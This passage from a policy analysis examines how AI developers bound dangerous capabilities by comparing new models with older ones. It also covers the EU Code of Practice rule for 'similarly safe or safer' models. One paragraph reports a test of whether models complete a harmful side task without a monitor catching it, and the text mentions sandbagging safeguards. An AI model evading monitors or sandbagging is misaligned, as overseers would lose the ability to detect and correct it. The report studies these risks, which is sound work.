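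The direct tests don't depend on that premise or on Sonnet 4. In software engineering, the threshold was 50%. Even if we treat the 45 problems as single independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on Haiku's score is about 48%, which is a narrow pass.

The biology results are harder to interpret. The score on each long-form virology task is roughly the product of the scores for sequence design and protocol design. Haiku scored 0.88 and 0.87 on protocol design in the two tasks, but its sequence design score was 0.87 in task 1 and only 0.19 in task 2. Anthropic concluded that it was "not robustly capable" at this work. This inconsistency matters less for an upper bound than it seems to, because someone planning an attack can choose the task on which the model is reliable.

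Anthropic described Haiku as well below the ASL-3 thresholds in every area, but its later practice suggests that the margin in biology was smaller than that. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating a score above 0.80 on the long-form tasks, or at least 0.221 on virology troubleshooting, as a notable capability. Haiku scored 0.76 on the long-form tasks, just short of the cutoff, and 0.32 on virology troubleshooting, which is above it. Anthropic uses these cutoffs to flag results for attention and not to define ASL-3, so Haiku's scores don't show that the decision was wrong.

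Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no human participants. For most of the results, that seems proportionate to a small model. Only the first virology task might have justified a more expensive test.

Anthropic handled checkpoints much better than OpenAI had with o1. It tested several, including some without safeguards, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests. It also tested the released version and found no statistically significant difference. However, the checkpoint that scores highest on most tests may not do so on all of them. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported the highest score any checkpoint achieved on each chemical and biological test, which is a safer basis for an upper bound on capabilities.

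SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5 that should have been the most useful to an attacker. It scored 42.9% on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, while an earlier version with safeguards scored 53.7%. SecureBio found that refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing safeguards could do little to raise scores. An evaluator who tested just the helpful-only version would have underestimated what the model could do.

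The ASL-2 decision was reasonable because Anthropic tested the model it was releasing. The comparison with Sonnet 4 added some support, particularly in hacking and on the tests for the next level, ASL-4, where Haiku scored clearly lower every time. Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the model posed "only limited risks" in producing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

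### Claude Sonnet 5

With Sonnet 5, Anthropic relied much more on results from other models. Its policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Sonnet 5 wasn't, so Anthropic compared it with earlier models and carried over most of its conclusions about them.

The argument about AI research is the best example of a ceiling inference in these releases. The threshold is for AI that could replace large teams of leading researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was below this threshold because the company had not seen AI double its pace of progress for a sustained period, and because Mythos 5 didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic then compared the models on five automated tests.

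| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 372 times | 285 times | 431 times |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.80 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up language model training | 51 times | 26 times | 70 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 24.7 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 70.4% | 76.1% | 85.3% |

Mythos 5 outperformed Sonnet 5 on all of these tests, mostly by wide margins, whereas Opus 4.7 did worse than Sonnet 5 on the compiler task. Mythos 5 was therefore the right reference model, and Anthropic wrote that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5".

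These tests can no longer rule out the dangerous capability in the strongest models, because recent frontier models pass the highest levels Anthropic set on all but the compiler task. But the tests can still show which models are more capable, so Anthropic could use them to extend a conclusion based on evidence that was harder to gather, and it didn't repeat its staff survey for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic could have added a more direct argument, which is that Sonnet 5 fell short on all three of the tests that have a level corresponding to 40 hours of human work. Those levels are a speed-up of 300 times, a forecasting error below 5.3, and 90% on the compiler task.

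The five tests measured individual runs, so they don't show how much research a laboratory could do with many copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, given the size of Mythos 5's lead.

The argument about new weapons is weaker. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns AI that could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion that Opus 4.8 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

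A model described as comparable to another can still be more capable. Anthropic used two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, the model studied measurements of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of new ones and designed its own. Sonnet 5 beat the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at prediction, but it trailed every other model tested except Sonnet 4.6. Its best designs scored lower than Sonnet 4.6's and about as well as Opus 4.7's.

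The other test asked models to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models in most conditions, but not Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 therefore can't be an upper bound for Sonnet 5 on this test. Mythos 5 would have been a stronger reference, as it was for AI research, provided Anthropic's evidence placed it below CB-2.

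The claim also covers more than Anthropic tested. CB-2 includes chemical weapons, but all five of the company's automated weapons tests for Sonnet 5 were about biology, and it did no dedicated red-teaming (adversarial testing by experts) for chemical weapons. The ceiling for new chemical weapons therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Sonnet 5 compares with earlier models in chemistry much as it does in biology.

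Anthropic treated Sonnet 5 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for help with known weapons, and applied strong safeguards. Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on virology troubleshooting, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. The safeguards didn't depend on such comparisons being exact, because no plausible correction to the scores would have justified weaker protection.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

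Anthropic used the same approach for its next two smaller models, as summarised on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds for autonomy and for chemical and biological weapons. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic applied the same conclusion to it.

The word "most" leaves a gap in this argument, because Sonnet 5.5 might do better than Opus 5.5 on a task closely related to the danger. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Such a small difference is weak evidence of which model would do better on a particular task. Anthropic described Sonnet 5.5 as "broadly similar to or less capable than" Opus 5.5 in AI research.

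The comparison was much clearer for new weapons. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5, partly because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research. That estimate would have to be far off for Sonnet 5.5 to be above a threshold that Opus 5.5 hadn't reached.

However, Anthropic chose Sonnet 5.5's safeguards by comparing it with Opus 5, an older model. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons was "similar to or below" that of Opus 5, so it gave Sonnet 5.5 only the protections it had used for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader protections, which also limit access to biology research that someone could use for harm. The comparison with Opus 5 has less room for error than the one with Opus 5.5. If Sonnet 5.5 were somewhat better than Opus 5 at the relevant work, it could still be below CB-2 but need some of the broader protections.

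Comparisons can also build on one another. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, and later used it as a standard for newer models. If each comparison allows a new model to be 5 points better than the previous one on some dangerous task, then after three comparisons the newest model could be 15 points better than the original. Developers can avoid this by comparing each new model directly with one that they have tested in depth, as Anthropic did when it compared both new models with Opus 5.5.

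Haiku 5.5 was further from the frontier, and Anthropic used only automated tests for its chemical and biological capabilities. It estimated that the model was more able to help develop new weapons than Sonnet 5, less able than Opus 5, and much less able than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. None of the last three had reached CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 hadn't either.

The one exception was that Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic didn't think this changed the conclusion, because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. That is a good reason if the danger requires one model to complete the whole process, but a weaker one if a user can give Haiku's predictions to another model that is better at design. Anthropic would have to test the models together to rule out that risk.

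Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 directly for alignment risk, the chance that a model causes harm by acting in ways its developer didn't intend, rather than relying on how its models ranked by capability. It noted that a less capable model can still pose this risk. It tested whether Haiku could complete a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. When the monitor couldn't read the models' reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Part of the difference came from Haiku often declining to try, a propensity that Anthropic could only discover by testing Haiku.

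Conclusions about small models can also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 its lighter safeguards. A year later, the company treated Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

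## The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

OpenAI and Anthropic made the comparisons described so far under their own policies. Under the European Code of Practice, a developer that can show a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one may skip several of the Code's duties, including independent external evaluation.

The voluntary Code appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

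A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's obligations and show in some other way that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the easier route to showing compliance a strong incentive to sign. The incentive grew in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations.

The rule, in Appendix 2, applies to each risk separately. The Code names four risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A small model could therefore qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence and still need the full assessment for loss of control. The wording also seems to allow a different reference model for each risk.

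### Which models can serve as the reference

In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a "safe reference model" has to meet three conditions.

1. It was on the market before the Code appeared, or its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office must have received the report, but the condition doesn't require it to have approved the report.

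2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

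"Safe" here means that a model's risk is acceptable, even if the model could cause harm. A developer may accept the risk of a very capable model because it has strong safeguards. A new model with the same capabilities but weaker safeguards would be more dangerous, so showing that the new model is no more capable isn't enough to show that its risk is also acceptable.

### What the new model has to show

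The new model also has to meet three conditions.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about. If the reference model only answers questions and the new one can operate laboratory equipment, for instance, the new model would probably fail.

2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk.

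3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The benchmark condition nearly requires the reference model to match or outperform the new one on every benchmark. The Code is stricter here than Anthropic was when it described Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

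The benchmarks can be quick, but they must meet the same standards as the Code's other model evaluations, including serious elicitation and precautions against sandbagging. Developers must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything they don't know about the reference model. The Code again gives no figure for this margin.

In the Code, "model" usually covers many versions, but in these comparisons it means a single version, so the developer must choose which versions to compare. Safeguards can change the result of the comparison, as they did for Medium and Large in the invented family of eight variants. Comparing the versions with the fewest safeguards avoids this problem.

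### What the status saves a developer

| Duty | Normal rule | With the status |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Qualified outsiders test the model, unless the developer can't find any despite an early search | No duty for that risk |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable versions and to matching versions with the fewest safeguards | No duty for that risk |
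| Regular updates | The developer updates the Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months | No duty, if the model has the status for every identified risk |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | No duty |

The developer still has to evaluate the model internally, decide whether its risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the claim that both models meet their conditions.

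A developer whose model has this status must still update its report when something undermines the case for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation at run time and better evaluation methods. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and the assessment behind it before releasing the changed model. A new Pro mode that materially raised a model's capabilities would therefore need a fresh assessment before release.

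Serious incidents can also require an update, even when they involve a "similar model". The Code's definition of that term includes safe reference models, so an incident with one can require an update for every model that depends on it.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, a separate measure still requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are no longer acceptable. The six months are for cases where the evidence has weakened but nobody has found an unacceptable risk, though that is still a long time given how quickly new models are released.

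### How much depends on "negligible"

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable reference model on ten independent benchmarks. If there are no ties and the developer allows no margin, the new model has an even chance of scoring lower on each benchmark and a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring lower on all ten.

A tolerance changes this greatly. Suppose each benchmark has 500 independent questions and both models get about 70% right, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The last column of the table is for a new model that is truly 5.8 points better on one benchmark and equal on the other nine.

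| Lead allowed on each benchmark | Chance that an equal model passes | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2.9 points | 18% | 3% |
| 5.8 points | 79% | 41% |
| 8.7 points | 99% | 83% |

A tolerance wide enough to accept most equally capable models will also accept many that are truly better on one benchmark, and that benchmark may be the one most relevant to the risk.

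The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" has at least two readings. A developer might ignore any lead that chance could explain, such as one below two standard errors. Two standard errors would be 5.8 points on a benchmark with 500 questions but about 17 points on one with 60. A developer could therefore make the test easier to pass by asking fewer questions.

Alternatively, "negligible" could refer to the size of the lead, say one point. An equally capable model would then pass the ten benchmarks only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 17,000 questions in each benchmark, too many for the benchmarks to count as light-weight.

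The required safety margin should rule out the first reading, since the developer has to allow for measurement error instead of benefiting from it. The non-inferiority test described earlier would meet this requirement, because the test is harder to pass with a small benchmark. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating the largest lead it will accept and the confidence it expects.

These difficulties mostly disappear when the new model is clearly weaker. If it answers 60% of questions correctly and the reference model answers 70%, it will score lower on all ten benchmarks more than 99% of the time, even with no tolerance. The rule is therefore much better suited to a smaller model in a flagship's family than to a new model that roughly matches an old one.

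The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. A model therefore doesn't lose its status for biological weapons because of a half-point lead in, say, translation. But to use the exception on a biology benchmark, a developer must know how much risk a few more points add. METR warns in the August 2025 version of a template that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. Without such a mapping, the developer would need other evidence that the increase is harmless.

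### Skills that quick benchmarks can miss

The Code doesn't specify which light-weight benchmarks to use, or how many. Each extra benchmark is another test the new model could fail, so developers have a reason to choose few. The words "relevant" and "state-of-the-art" limit developers' choice, but fixing the list before anyone sees the scores would limit it more.

Even a good list can miss a specialised skill. In the invented family, Coder had extra training on security work but scored below Large on both cybersecurity benchmarks. It would meet the benchmark condition with Large as its reference. The developer knows about the extra training, so the condition on known differences should exclude Coder, or at least require the developer to explain why the training doesn't matter. That condition is a weaker safeguard against skills that appear unexpectedly, because it covers only differences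 that the developer knows about and could reasonably expect to matter.

Benchmark scores also don't reflect a model's price, which affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. Under the Code's recitals, developers should consider the computing resources available when people run a model, and a large fall in price could count as a reasonable ground to think the risk is higher. But the rule doesn't mention price, so a developer could easily overlook it.

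Propensities are a particular problem when assessing loss-of-control risk, because models often rank differently on propensities than on capabilities. The developer must consider known differences in propensity, and its internal evaluations may reveal some. However, the rule doesn't require it to compare propensity scores as it does capability scores. Developers should make that comparison before they claim "similarly safe or safer" status for loss of control.

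A mistake in any of these areas is harder to catch because the status removes external evaluations before release and guaranteed outside access afterwards. The AI Office can still examine the developer's justification, but it would rely mainly on the developer's own tests.

### Older models and chains of comparisons

Models that were on the market before the Code can serve as references without a full assessment under it. The chairs who led its drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time.

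This exception needs care when the reference model is one like Claude 4 Opus. METR's August template notes that Anthropic took the precautionary view that the model might have reached its threshold for help with biological weapons, and added matching safeguards. A developer with no reasonable grounds to consider the risk unacceptable could still use Claude 4 Opus as a reference. But a new model that matched its capabilities without similar safeguards should fail the condition on known differences.

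The exception can also leave both models without external evaluation under the Code, the old one because it came before the Code and the new one because it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The exception matters less each year for the leading developers, whose new models soon outperform anything from early 2025, but it may remain useful to developers further behind.

It is less clear whether a model with the status can become the reference for another. If it could, small increases might add up from one comparison to the next. A reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment. The Code describes models that lose the status as still having parts of that assessment to complete, which suggests that a model with the status doesn't qualify. But a developer could argue that it has completed every part that applied to its model. An explicit ban on using models with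 the status as references would remove the doubt.

### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is that repeating an assessment may add little. Under the Code's recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, commented on an earlier draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

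The number of models the AI Act may cover strengthens this argument. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The chairs drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to narrow the scope of the obligations. If it doesn't, the rule at least reduces the work required for models well below the frontier.

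Qualified outside evaluators may also be scarce, and the Code provides for developers who can't find any. Testing a small model that is clearly weaker than an accepted model in the same family leaves evaluators less time for the next flagship.

These are good reasons to exempt a clearly weaker model that has the same kind of training and safeguards as its reference. They are much less persuasive for a model that roughly equals its reference, because exempting it depends on a generous tolerance and saves only one assessment of a model near the top of the range.

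### From derived models to similar ones

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) instead called for developers to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. It allowed them to skip external assessment before release if a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe".

METR's template for company safety policies shows how a developer might have applied this. Under the version METR wrote for the third draft, a developer that makes minor modifications to a model it has already assessed may omit some or all of the usual process if the reasons for accepting the original "clearly apply" to the new model. The template gives the draft's "safely derived models" as an example.

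The final rule doesn't require one model to derive from the other, so it can cover two models trained separately. This makes the rule more widely useful, but in that case developers can't use shared training as evidence that the models are similar.

The old idea may also have become less necessary. The final version of the template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), quotes Commission guidelines that treat a developer's further training of a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The existing assessment and the duty to update it therefore cover fine-tunes by the original developer. The comparison rule matters most for models from separate pre-training runs, such as a flagship and a smaller sibling trained from scratch.

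METR's template follows the final rule closely but is stricter in places. Its list of differences to check includes the model's architecture and context of use, which the Code's list doesn't name. METR also tightened the template between August and November 2025. The August version let developers take a shortcut by running lighter tests to confirm that the model remained within established bounds. The November version lists these tests among the things developers still have to do.

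The November version also gives a developer a six-month grace period if a model loses the status because its reference model's status changed. If the comparison fails for another reason, such as the new model being more capable than the benchmarks suggested, the full process applies immediately. This reading is sensible because the Code grants the six months only for the loss of a reference model. METR doesn't present the template as its own recommendation, however, and says it doesn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

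Outsiders may struggle to find out which developers use the rule. A developer has to explain in the Model Report why it can use the rule, but the report goes to the AI Office, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model with "similarly safe or safer" status. A public system card that compares a small model with a larger one, as Anthropic's recent ones do, doesn't show whether the company has claimed the status under the Code. The AI Office could list the models with the status publicly, along with the risk and the reference model for each, without revealing test details that would help an attacker.
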